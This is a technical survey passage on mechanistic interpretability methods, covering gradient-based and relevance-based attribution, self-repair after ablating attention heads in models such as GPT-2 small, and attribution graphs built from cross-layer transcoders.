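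Hanna and colleagues evaluated the scores by using them to select circuits, replacing the activations on all edges outside each circuit with values from the altered prompt, and measuring how much of the model's performance remained. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits preserved at least as much performance as EAP's, and on many tasks more. Circuits selected with exact patching scores sometimes did better than both. A better circuit is only indirect evidence that the individual estimates are more accurate, because even exact patching measures each edge's effect with the rest of the network intact, whereas the circuit test replaces the activations on all outside edges at once. Overlap with a known circuit did not reliably indicate how much performance a circuit preserved, since EAP's and EAP-IG's circuits both overlapped well with the reference circuits but differed in preserved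 performance.

More recently, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) compared integrated gradients with single interventions in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, a study of how a suggestion in the prompt changes a model's judgement of ethical dilemmas. They trained a small module that adds a vector, or edit, at each token position so that the model responds as if the suggestion were present or absent. They then used integrated gradients to divide the module's success among the edits. For each response, they removed ten edits one at a time, five with the highest scores and five chosen at random. The median rank correlation between an edit's score and the effect of removing it was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.36 and 0.53 using the edit's length alone. The scores are informative, but they come from a path on which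 all edits grow together, so they would not match single removals perfectly even with infinitely many integration steps.

### Replacing the gradient with relevance coefficients

RelP, the method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with the coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. Both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass. The researchers compared both with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts with the names swapped. The table gives each method's correlation with activation patching for some of their eight models, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

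| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching has a correlation of 0.006, and RelP has a correlation of 0.956. For attention outputs, RelP is mostly only a little better, and in GPT-2 small it is slightly worse. In that model, a visible part of the difference between the two methods comes from the first MLP, where Nanda had earlier found attribution patching unreliable. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP reaches only 0.55 to 0.62. These correlations don't measure errors in overall scale, and a few large values can dominate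 them.

A modified gradient predicts interventions better than the correct one. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues attribute the improvement to the noise in ordinary gradients, but the rules suggest a more specific reason. For a neuron with input $z$ and output $g(z)$, the exact coefficient for a change from $z$ to $z'$ is the slope of the chord (the straight line) between those two points on the curve. The gradient is the slope of the tangent at $z$, and the frozen gate, $g(z)/z$, is the slope of the chord from 0 to $z$. Because the frozen gate also measures slope over a finite distance, it can be closer than the gradient to the exact coefficient when the change is large.

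| Change in a GELU neuron's input | Exact slope | Chord (frozen gate) | Tangent (gradient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 0 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 1.085 |
| 2 to −1 | 0.704 | 0.977 | 1.085 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.159 | −0.083 |
| 2 to 3 | 1.041 | 0.977 | 1.085 |
| 2 to 1.9 | 1.091 | 0.977 | 1.085 |

The chord is exact when the neuron's whole input goes to zero. It is also more accurate than the tangent when a patch switches the neuron off or switches a silent neuron on. In the second case, the tangent has the wrong sign. The tangent is more accurate for small changes and for changes that move the input further from zero.

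Freezing the normalization scale works similarly. Take RMSNorm at (3, 4), where the second output is 1.13, and replace the vector with (4, 3). Both vectors have a root mean square of 3.54, so the second output falls by $1/3.54=0.283$, as the frozen scale predicts. The true Jacobian predicts a fall of 0.238, because a small step from (3, 4) in this direction shortens the vector. Whenever the replacement has the same length as the original, the frozen scale gives the exact change in the normalized vector. Swapping two names in a prompt probably changes the content of the residual stream much more than its length, which would explain why RelP helps so much there.

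### Relevance scores and leave-one-out effects

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports less favorable results for relevance propagation. It compares relevance scores with the effect of removing one input at a time, and traces the disagreement to two parts of the attention mechanism.

The first is multiplication. AttnLRP gives each factor of a product half the relevance. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24, the inputs get relevances of 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$. Both networks compute the same function, and removing any single input lowers the output by 24 in both. You et al. confirmed that the relevances depend on the grouping in small networks with linear attention, trained on handwritten digits.

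The second is the softmax, through which AttnLRP passes relevance using a first-order approximation at the observed scores. You et al. argue that when several scores are large but similar, the attention weights look nearly uniform and the approximation hardly distinguishes the inputs, although removing one input could change the output considerably.

They then compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which freezes the attention weights, in the language model BERT on two sets of film reviews. CP-LRP's scores correlated better with the effects of removing single tokens. Testing one layer at a time, they found that freezing attention helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be better in the early ones. AttnLRP did better on tests that remove or insert tokens cumulatively in order of their scores. Which rule is more faithful therefore depends on whether tokens are removed one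 at a time or cumulatively.

The two papers are compatible because they test different rules on different interventions. RelP's experiments applied the special rules to activation functions, normalization and, in the models with gated MLPs, the multiplicative gate. Attention kept its ordinary gradient, so the experiments did not use the softmax rule that You and colleagues criticise. The components were also internal, so their relevance passed through only the later layers, whereas relevance for an input token passes through every attention layer.

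For products, the right coefficient depends on what the intervention changes. If only one factor goes to zero, the gradient is exact and the half rule predicts half the effect. If both go to zero together, the half rule is exact and the gradient terms add up to twice the effect. Patching only the attention weights is an example of the first case, and intervening on a component that feeds both the gate and the linear path of a gated MLP is closer to the second. The chord argument concerns functions of one input, such as a neuron's activation function, so it doesn't determine how to divide credit between two factors.

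### Calibrating the gradient with a few interventions

When a gradient misestimates every component's effect by roughly the same factor, one can run a few real interventions, fit the factor, and multiply all the scores by it. This takes less work than using second derivatives or special rules.

Erramilli tested this on a small transformer trained on sequences from two hidden Markov models, which are random processes whose visible tokens depend on an unseen state. The components were 32 combinations of layer and token position, and each intervention changed several of them at once. Erramilli used some interventions for fitting and others for testing. At the smaller of two intervention sizes, the raw gradient explained 94.3% of the variance in the test effects ($R^2=.943$). At the larger size, the responses saturated, the gradient overpredicted them, and $R^2$ dropped to .818. One fitted factor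 raised $R^2$ to .960. A method that estimates the important components afresh from the interventions reached .969, so the single factor achieved most of the available improvement. Eight interventions were enough for an average $R^2$ of .948.

Multiplying every prediction by a common factor changes the predicted sizes but not the ranking of the components. If a component's gradient is zero because of saturation, its predicted effect stays at zero. A common factor also can't represent an interaction. In a simulated system where Erramilli had included two pairwise interactions between components, every method without pair terms had an $R^2$ below 0.5, however well it was calibrated.

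Erramilli turns this into a test for when to stop adding terms to the correction. One fits the simplest correction on one set of interventions, then checks its predictions on another set, at the size of change that matters for the intended use. If the remaining error is no larger than the noise, the simplest correction is enough. If not, one adds terms, such as separate factors for groups of components or products for pairs, and keeps them only if they reliably improve predictions on new interventions.

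On the IOI task, the test shows that more terms are needed. Erramilli removed random subsets of the name movers, their backups and the negative name movers from GPT-2 small. An additive model of the three groups explained 75% of the variance in held-out effects. Adding one term for the interaction between name movers and negative name movers raised this to 89% and cut the average error by a third.

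Erramilli tested the additive map for refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B at an intervention size not used in fitting. Adding terms for all 28 pairs of the eight intervention directions increased the average error by 0.3%, with a 95% interval from a 3.6% increase to a 5.7% reduction. The interval leaves room for a small benefit, but the data give no reason to add these terms for interventions of this kind.

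## Self-repair: when removing a component does not remove its term

On one set of IOI prompts, the forward terms of GPT-2 small's three name mover heads add up to 2.52, almost the whole logit difference of 2.57. Setting the outputs of all three heads to zero lowers the logit difference by only 0.28. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and attributes the gap to *self-repair*, in which removing a component changes the outputs of later parts of the network in a way that offsets part of the drop. This does not require any mechanism that detects the damage.

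### The accounting identity

Let $T_k$ be the forward term of component $k$ in the intact run (its direct logit attribution), and $T'_k$ its term in a run without component $c$. Both use the normalization scale $\sigma$ of the intact run. If the final residual stream of the second run has the scale $\sigma'$, the logit difference changes by

$$\Delta D = -T_c \;+ \sum_{k\ \text{after}\ c}\big(T'_k - T_k\big) \;+\; \Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\Big)\sum_{k} T'_k$$

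Removing the component eliminates its own term, changes the terms of later heads and MLPs, and rescales everything that remains. The middle sum omits earlier components because their outputs don't change. The identity is exact because it only subtracts one sum from another. If the baseline isn't zero, $T'_c - T_c$ replaces $-T_c$.

The total effect of the component is $-\Delta D$, which equals $T_c$ only if the other two parts are zero or cancel. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the sum of these two parts. If a head has a term of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. If the self-repair were 0.7, removing the head would raise the logit by 0.2, so the total effect and the forward term would have opposite signs. The other two parts can also lower the logit further. An S-inhibition head in the IOI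 circuit acts mainly by steering the name movers, so most of its effect comes from changes in their terms.

Gong and colleagues' measurements account for the 2.52. The fourth row below is the logit difference minus the heads' terms.

| Part of the sum | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.567 | 1.680 | +1.113 |
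| The other 133 heads | −0.773 | 0.392 | +1.165 |
| MLPs, embeddings and constants | 0.261 | 0.218 | −0.043 |
| Logit difference | 2.574 | 2.290 | −0.284 |

Each column uses its own run's normalization scale, so the effect of rescaling is spread over the rows. Together, the changes in the other rows offset 89% of the lost terms. Slightly more than half of the heads' compensation came from heads outside the known backup group.

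### Normalization

If only the final normalization follows a component, the middle sum is zero and the total effect equals the direct effect defined earlier. If removing the component reduces the norm of the residual stream, $\sigma/\sigma'$ is above 1 and the remaining terms grow, as in the earlier RMSNorm example, where the output rose.

In language models the ratio is usually much closer to 1, but it scales the whole output. A ratio of 1.02 adds 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.56 and 0.2 to a difference of 10. Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's forward term was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its value on other text, on 99% when they used its mean, and on all of them when they used zero. They suggest that a head with a large term tends to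 write in the same direction as other components that predict the same token, so removing it shortens the sum.

Pythia models compute attention and MLPs in parallel, so only the final normalization can change in response to removing a last-layer head. For one such head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's term was positive.

Across several models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They consider this a rough figure. It covers only the tokens with the largest direct effects, and they limited the fraction on each token to between 0 and 100% because extreme values dominated the unrestricted averages. The 30% is a share of the head's direct effect, although their discussion also uses it as a share of total self-repair.

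### The Hydra effect and erasure by MLPs

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) published the first study of self-repair in a larger model, *The Hydra Effect*. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced each attention layer's output with values from other prompts, then compared the resulting drop in the logit of the model's top token with the layer's forward term for that token. They had expected the drop to be at least as large as the term, since removing a layer should also disrupt later ones, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

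"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports two kinds of response to removing an attention layer. Sometimes a later attention layer increased its own term, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. In one example, removing layer 18 strengthened layer 20, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs also responded. They normally lowered the logit of the top token, but lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was missing. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, had been suggested as a cause of backup heads in GPT-2. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so self-repair can arise without it.

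A total effect of zero can mean different things, depending on how a later component responds to the removal. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a component that writes $u$ and a later one that responds to it. In *erasure*, the later component writes $-u$ when the first is present and nothing when it is removed, so the output is zero in both cases. In *replacement*, the later component writes nothing when the first is present and $u$ when it is removed, so the output is $u$ in both cases. The first component has a forward term of $u$ and a total effect of zero in both systems. Zero fairly describes what the pair adds to the intact output under erasure, but under replacement the first component supplies all of that output.

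In the intact run, the later component's term is negative under erasure and near zero under replacement, so its value distinguishes the two cases. Partial erasure, which cancels only some of the first component's term, is probably more common.

Rushing and Nanda traced erasure to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, they removed one late attention head on the tokens where its term was largest. On more than 40% of these tokens, a single neuron in the last MLP offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect. The neurons responsible varied between prompts. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, so the few strong neurons account for only part of the MLP's response.

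Rushing and Nanda also tested how regular self-repair is outside factual prompts. McGrath and colleagues had found a close linear relationship in some layers between the size of the lost term and the later layers' response. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost term explained 92% of the variance in that response. On ordinary text, Rushing and Nanda found self-repair of single heads in every model family they tried, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original term. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the forward term had no clear relationship to the effect of removal. An average repair rate therefore can't reliably correct an ablation score on a particular prompt.

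### Backup heads and copy suppression

When the name mover heads in the IOI circuit are removed, other heads replace part of their contribution, and the negative name mover heads erase less. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains why the negative heads erase less. When earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, one of these heads, 10.7, attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that token's logit. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction, so the head suppresses it less. The same mechanism can help the model on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, the head lowers the logit of a second "love", which favors the correct word, "war". An ablation that preserved only this mechanism kept 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions on web text.

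This makes self-repair a by-product, because the negative heads have less to suppress when the name movers no longer promote "Mary". McDougall and colleagues removed name movers and measured how much each later head's term changed. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total increase in the logit difference. This fits the table above, where heads outside the backup group supplied about half of the compensation.

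Backup heads copy names as name movers do, but they attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to that name more and raise its logit.

McDougall and colleagues tested whether backup heads detect the predicted name itself in the residual stream. They fed the name movers' changed output to the later heads but left out the direction that raises the name's logit. Most backup heads responded almost the same way, so they must be responding to something else that the name movers write, which the study did not identify.

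Rushing and Nanda offer a more general hypothesis, which they call speculative, that each layer treats the residual stream as a partial answer and adds what is missing. An early head that completes a task would then also erase the signal that the task is unfinished. If that head were removed, the signal would remain and a later head would complete the task. Backup name movers sometimes copy names on ordinary text, which suggests that they do more than replace missing heads. However, Rushing and Nanda's informal impression was that the model does not compensate for the removal of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences.

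### Attention scores that cover for each other

Softmax attention can compensate for the removal of a score within the head, before any later component is affected. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* gives an example with three positions, attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. If we remove the first position's score, the softmax moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. If we remove the scores of both the first and second positions, the weight moves to the third position and the output falls to 0.

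This form of self-repair does not appear in the accounting identity, because the head's output and all later terms are the same in both runs. The shift is visible only if we split the head's term by position, which gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0 before the removal and 0, 1 and 0 after it.

Gradients miss it too. Let $s_k$ be the attention weight on position $k$, $a_k$ the score behind it, and $g_k$ the derivative of the output $y$ with respect to that weight. The derivative with respect to one score is

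$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} = s_j\sum_{k} s_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

If all the positions with substantial weight have the same $g$, every difference with substantial weight is zero. This differs from the saturation discussed earlier, where one position had nearly all the weight. Scores of 4, 4 and 0 with the same three values give weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. Setting either of the first two scores to zero lowers the output by 0.009, but setting both to zero lowers it by 0.324.

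The paper found an average of 65 to 1,200 such cases per input among the most important attention weights in trained models, depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The count depends on arbitrary thresholds for "similar" and "substantial", so it doesn't measure what share of self-repair comes from attention.

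The proposed remedy, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes only the backward pass. It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which flattens the weights. In the example above, a temperature of 2 raises the third position's weight from 0.009 to 0.063, so its value, which differs from the others, has more influence on the gradient. GIM also freezes the normalization scale and applies the half rule to products. On a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, GIM averaged 2.13 on a score that rewards preserved performance, compared with 1.56 for the better of two versions of EAP-IG. On a second measure, which ignores the sign of the scores, the two methods were about equal.

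The temperature change usually contributed least in the paper's tests of GIM's rankings of input tokens. For Llama-3.2-3B on yes-or-no questions, for example, a score for how much the top-ranked tokens matter was 0.72 with or without the temperature change, but below 0.5 without either of the other changes. GIM also assumes that an intervention affects all the interacting scores at once. If the intervention affects only one of them, the small individual effect is the correct prediction.

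### Finding backups by removing what they back up

Removing groups of heads shows how much single ablations miss. Gong and colleagues measured these drops in the IOI logit difference, again with zero as the baseline:

| Heads removed | Sum of the single drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group the effects nearly add up, so joint tests of the name movers alone would not reveal the interaction between the groups. Removing both groups together causes a drop of 1.30, which is 0.72 more than the sum of the drops from removing each group separately. This is still far below 3.09, the sum of the 11 heads' forward terms, so the remaining components still compensate for much of the loss.

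To find backup heads without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues first choose a primary set, here the three name movers. For every other head, they measure how much removing it changes the logits in the intact model and how much it changes them when the primary set is already missing. The head's score is the second amount minus the first, so a head that matters equally in both cases scores zero, however important it is.

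The amount covers the whole vocabulary, not just the two names. If $v_t$ is the change in the logit of token $t$ and $p_t$ the token's probability in the intact model, the size of the change is

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_t p_t\,(v_t-\bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v=\sum_t p_t v_t$$

averaged over prompts. Subtracting $\bar v$ removes any shift common to all logits. The method needs two runs per candidate head and two shared runs, and no gradients.

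Gong and colleagues tested it against the eight documented backup heads. The table gives the probability that a random backup head ranks above a random other head, so 0.5 is chance.

| Measure | Intact model | Name movers removed | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |

Ranking heads by the change in their direct logit attribution did better still, at 0.971, but researchers had originally identified the backups by a very similar measurement. Forward, differential and causal scores can all find these heads if one compares the two states, and making that comparison matters more here than which score is used. Despite the high average rankings, only four of the eight heads that scored highest by removal effect were documented backups.

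Two controls support the interpretation. Removing other sets of three heads, matched for the damage their removal causes, reduced the score to about 0.40, so the score depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage. Holding the normalization scales at their intact values raised the score to 0.983, so rescaling does not produce the result.

In a further test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the documented backups' outputs at their values in the intact model. The logit difference fell by another 0.57, which confirms that the backups' response matters. This drop is only about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' terms had grown, probably because other components compensated when the backups were held fixed.

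Evidence from other settings is weaker. Across 12 tests covering four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, the scores agreed in direction with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In each of eight other language models, removing induction heads along with ten further heads chosen by the method did more damage than removing them along with ten random heads. However, in three of these models, choosing the ten heads by ordinary single ablation did more damage than choosing them by the method.

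### Does a null result mean a component is unimportant?

Circuit searches often discard components whose removal hardly changes the output. Rushing and Nanda partly defend this practice. A search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Since repair is incomplete on ordinary text, removing those few should still noticeably change the output. They add that borderline components may be misclassified, and that repair can be complete on narrow tasks.

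The defence is weak for IOI, which is a narrow task. Ablating one name mover alone has an average effect of 0.10, or 4% of the logit difference, so a strict threshold could exclude the heads that write nearly all of that difference. Checking forward terms would prevent this mistake. An ablation that holds all later components and the normalization scale at their intact values would also prevent it, because the drop in the logit difference then equals the head's term.

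Neither check detects a backup that is completely inactive in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove this with a simple output,

$$y = q + (1-q)\,b$$

where $q$ is 1 if the primary component is present and 0 if it is missing, and the backup $b$ is 1. In the intact model, removing $b$ changes nothing, and the derivative with respect to $b$ is zero. If we freeze the coefficient $1-q$, the forward term of $b$ is zero as well. A component with no connection to the output would get the same three scores. Yet once the primary is gone, $b$ supplies the whole output.

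A null result therefore supports only the claim that, on these prompts and with this replacement value, the output does not depend on the component as long as the rest of the network works normally. This justifies pruning that one component for the task, but not pruning several such components together, since each may be harmless to remove only because the others remain. The result also doesn't show which components produced the answer in the intact run.

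Joint ablations can test for this kind of dependence, but only within the groups of components that researchers think to remove. Gong and colleagues' method makes it practical to search for backups once the primary set is known, but they leave open how to find that set.

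## Attribution graphs: what an edge weight means

The forward terms so far split one output, usually a logit difference, among components. An attribution graph does the same for hundreds of intermediate quantities on a single prompt, and each of its edges is one forward term. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced the best-known version at Anthropic and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most nodes are learned features, so a path through the graph can be read as an account of how the model got from prompt to answer. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path runs from features for "sport" to the logit of "basketball", and another runs to the same logit from features for Michael Jordan. How far we can trust such an account depends on what the edge weights measure.

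### Making a model linear for one prompt

To obtain the features, Ameisen and colleagues train a *transcoder*, a wide network that takes an MLP's input and learns to reproduce its output with only a few units active at a time. These units are the features. In their *cross-layer* version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

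$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token, and an error of 21.7%.

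Replacing all the MLPs with these reconstructions changes the model considerably. On prompts that the 18-layer model completes correctly but without great confidence, the version with the largest transcoder predicts the same most likely token only half the time. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the transcoder's reconstruction error as a constant vector at each layer and position. These vectors appear in the graph as *error nodes*, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the attention weights and normalization scales. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) freezes them with PyTorch's *detach* operation, as Golden did for the detached Jacobian.

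The resulting *local replacement model* reproduces every activation and logit of the original model on that prompt. As with Golden's reconstructions, the match holds by construction. Even a transcoder that always produced zeros would give the same match, because the error nodes would then contain the complete MLP outputs.

### The edge formula

The only nonlinearity left is JumpReLU, which acts on a feature after its inputs have been summed. Between the activation of one feature and the input to another, everything is linear. The edge from source $s$ to target $t$ is

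$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $h_t$ the target's *pre-activation*, its value before the threshold. The sum runs over all earlier features, token embeddings and error nodes, leaving biases aside. The *virtual weight* $w_{s\to t}$ is the amount that one unit of the source's activation adds to $h_t$:

$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^{\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{\ell}\, e_t$$

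Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector that the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the vector with which the target reads the residual stream. The matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}_{\ell}$, which connects the two positions and layers, is a sum over all routes through the residual stream and the attention heads. Each head on a route contributes its observed attention weight times its value and output matrices.

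The edges are forward terms, although they are computed with a backward pass. One pass per target computes all its incoming edges, with stop-gradients on the attention weights, normalization scales and MLP outputs. The stop-gradients remove every term in which a nonlinear part changes with the source, leaving the derivative of a linear function. Multiplying this derivative by the source's activation gives one summand of $h_t$. If the target is a logit, the edge is the feature's contribution to it without passing through another MLP.

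The stop-gradient on MLP outputs also ends each edge at the next feature. The detached Jacobian includes influence through an MLP with its gates frozen, whereas an attribution graph represents that influence as separate edges into and out of the features that replace the MLP.

The edges also depend on the transcoder. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer give a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapses them into features at layer 1. The edges in both graphs add up exactly to the pre-activations, so checking the sums can't show which graph is better. Ameisen and colleagues value the shorter paths because they are easier to read, but acknowledge that the cross-layer graph would be unfaithful if the original model amplifies the signal step by step.

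### An edge, a derivative and a removal

A small example shows how an edge differs from the other two measures. A source feature with activation $a=2$ is active at an earlier position. A head at the last position divides its attention between that position and its own, with scores of $a$ and 0, so the source feature affects both where the head looks and what it copies. The value it copies from the earlier position is $a$. From its own position it copies a value of 1, which comes from the token embedding. A target feature with a threshold of 1 reads the result:

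$$h(a) = p\,a + (1-p)\cdot 1, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

At $a=2$ the attention weight $p$ is 0.881 and $h$ is 1.88, so the target is active. Its incoming edges are 1.76 from the source feature and 0.12 from the embedding.

The true derivative, $h'(a) = p + p(1-p)(a-1) = 0.986$, includes the attention weight's response to $a$. Removing the source feature lowers both $p$ and $h$ to 0.5, which puts $h$ below the threshold.

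| Quantity for the source feature | Target's pre-activation | Target's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Edge weight | 1.76 | – |
| True derivative times activation | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| Drop after removal, attention frozen | 1.76 | 1.88 |
| Drop after removal, attention recomputed | 1.38 | 1.88 |

The edge weight is larger than the drop in pre-activation because the head shifts its attention to its own position, which makes up for part of the loss. It is smaller than the drop in activation because the threshold also cuts off the embedding's contribution. This second difference remains even if we freeze the attention weights.

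Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away. The comparison is apt for large changes. For small changes, a first-order Taylor approximation is better because it has the correct slope as well as the correct value at that point, while the local replacement model generally has only the correct value. In the example, the replacement model's slope is 0.881 instead of 0.986, so halving a small change only halves the error.

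### Testing graphs by perturbing features

Evidence that a graph describes the original model has to come from interventions. Ameisen and colleagues invert a group of related features, setting it to the negative of its usual activation, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. For "36+59=", the graph for Haiku separates a path that computes the last digit from paths that estimate the size of the sum. Inverting the features for a last digit of 6 suppressed the last-digit path, left the size estimate mostly intact, and changed the answer from 95 to 98, which supports the separation. The exact answer is harder to interpret, because 98 ends in the same digit as 9 + 9, but inverting the features for the 9 gave 91 rather than 92, which would match the last digit of 6 + 6.

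A cross-layer feature writes to several layers. Adding a change at each layer could count the feature's effect more than once, because the change at one layer may already alter what the next layer computes. The researchers therefore calculate the altered MLP outputs for a chosen range of layers in advance and hold them fixed. After that range, the model runs normally, except that the attention weights keep their original values.

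This design makes part of the test automatic. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is nearly the same linear calculation as the edge itself, and Ameisen and colleagues say that an experiment confirms it "for free". The test is informative for longer chains, where it checks whether suppressing feature A also suppresses feature C when A excites B and B excites C.

For a more systematic check, they removed every feature from the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the change in each later feature. They compared this with an *influence* score that covers all paths between two nodes. To compute it, they take the absolute values of the edges, rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1, and add up the powers of the resulting matrix $N$:

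$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I-N)^{-1} - I$$

The rank correlation between influence and the size of the removal effect was 0.72, which is good support for the graphs' ranking of connections. But taking absolute values discards the signs, and rescaling discards the original sizes, so the result doesn't show that an edge of 1.76 predicts a drop of 1.76, or even a drop rather than a rise.

Another test made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, with attention frozen in both, and compared the downstream effects. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the squared size of the original model's response, a cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least $1-0.8^2=0.36$, so most of the error at this layer comes from the direction of the response and not its size.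 The discrepancies compounded over several layers, especially in the sizes of the responses, which diverged more for larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization scales cause this, which is plausible because real normalization would limit the growth of a disturbance.

Another reason for caution is that the case studies test the direction of an effect much better than its size. Setting features to zero often changes the output too little, so the researchers clamp them to negative multiples of their original values. In a graph for completing an acronym with "DAG", inverting the feature for saying a middle "A" had only a minor effect, and a clear effect required a factor of −5. The researchers also usually choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect.

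Later studies have tested individual edges on a larger scale. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compared edge weights with the measured change in the target's pre-activation in 36,000 interventions and reported substantial agreement, but it tested only the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) included weaker edges, testing 870 ordered pairs of features per graph in the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell]. When predicted influence was low or moderate, actual effects could differ by a factor of ten or more between pairs with similar predictions.

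### Explaining where a head attends

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the attribution graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. The edge is a correct forward term, but it leaves out why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

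Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of the gap by decomposing the attention scores. If the residual stream is $\sum_i a_i v_i$ at the query position and $\sum_j b_j u_j$ at the key position, the score between them is, up to a constant factor,

$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\; v_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, u_j$$

The sums include bias and error terms as well as features. Each summand pairs a feature at the attending position with one at a position it might attend to. For "Sally", the relevant heads attend to names in general and, more specifically, to the names of aunts or uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

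The pair terms sum to the score, but the effects of removing each query and key feature separately sum to twice the score, because the score is a product of the query and the key.

A decomposition of the score also doesn't fully explain the attention weight, which depends on the scores at all other positions too. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for those positions but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. In the example above, the source feature contributes 2 to its position's score. Removing it lowers the weight from 0.881 to 0.5, but the size of that drop also depends on the competing score of 0.

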